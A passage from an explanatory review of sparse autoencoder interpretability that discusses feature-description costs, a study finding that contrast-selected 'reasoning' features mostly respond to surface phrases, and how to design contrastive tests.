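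Testing was also expensive. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing a description, but InterpAgent cost under one cent per feature with GPT-4o mini. At the higher prices, an agent makes sense for a few important features but not for a whole SAE.

### Contrasts between groups of text

Researchers sometimes use contrasts to find features as well as to describe them. To find a "reasoning" feature, for instance, they may compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features selected this way track reasoning.

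A contrast between two groups of texts controls only for what the groups share. If both are in English, the contrast won't select a feature that activates on all English. But if one group is worked solutions to maths problems and the other is ordinary web pages, they differ in subject, vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning. A feature that responds to any of these differences can look like a reasoning feature, and adding more texts of the same two kinds won't help.

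For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in activation between the groups. They then took a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature and inserted them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result, which makes a positive result more likely. Even so, a large share of these features clearly responded to superficial cues.

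A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 features that had passed this test. Some were texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that might fail to activate it. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not reasoning followed.

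This definition is strict because a feature must not respond to surface cues and must still activate when the wording changes. The language model also had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many useful features might fail such a test. It would help to know how often features with a well-established meaning fail it. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out the possibility that reasoning depends on many features together.

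They suggest that one reason SAEs might favour cues is that a penalty on activation can preserve a simple cue and lose a more varied pattern. Suppose reasoning text always contains the same cue, with a strength of 1 along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning has a strength of 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. Both parts have the same total energy, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the directions are at right angles and the activation penalty is λ = 0.4, the best sparse code reduces each strength by λ/2 = 0.2 and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. The code therefore keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8 and loses the rest of the reasoning. Real SAEs are more complicated than this example.

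The right contrast depends on what a description claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a grammatical feature should keep tracking the grammatical difference when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word may stop activating when that word is replaced. If a paraphrase turns off a supposed reasoning feature, that counts against the reasoning description but not against the description "activates on 'Let's break down'".

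Contrastive pairs reduce the number of possible explanations, but the feature may still depend on what the two sides share. If the feature activates on "won't stop" and not on "can't stop", the word "stop" can't explain the difference. The feature might still require "stop", or it might activate on "won't" before any verb. To find out, a researcher has to keep "won't" and change the verb, for example by testing "won't start".
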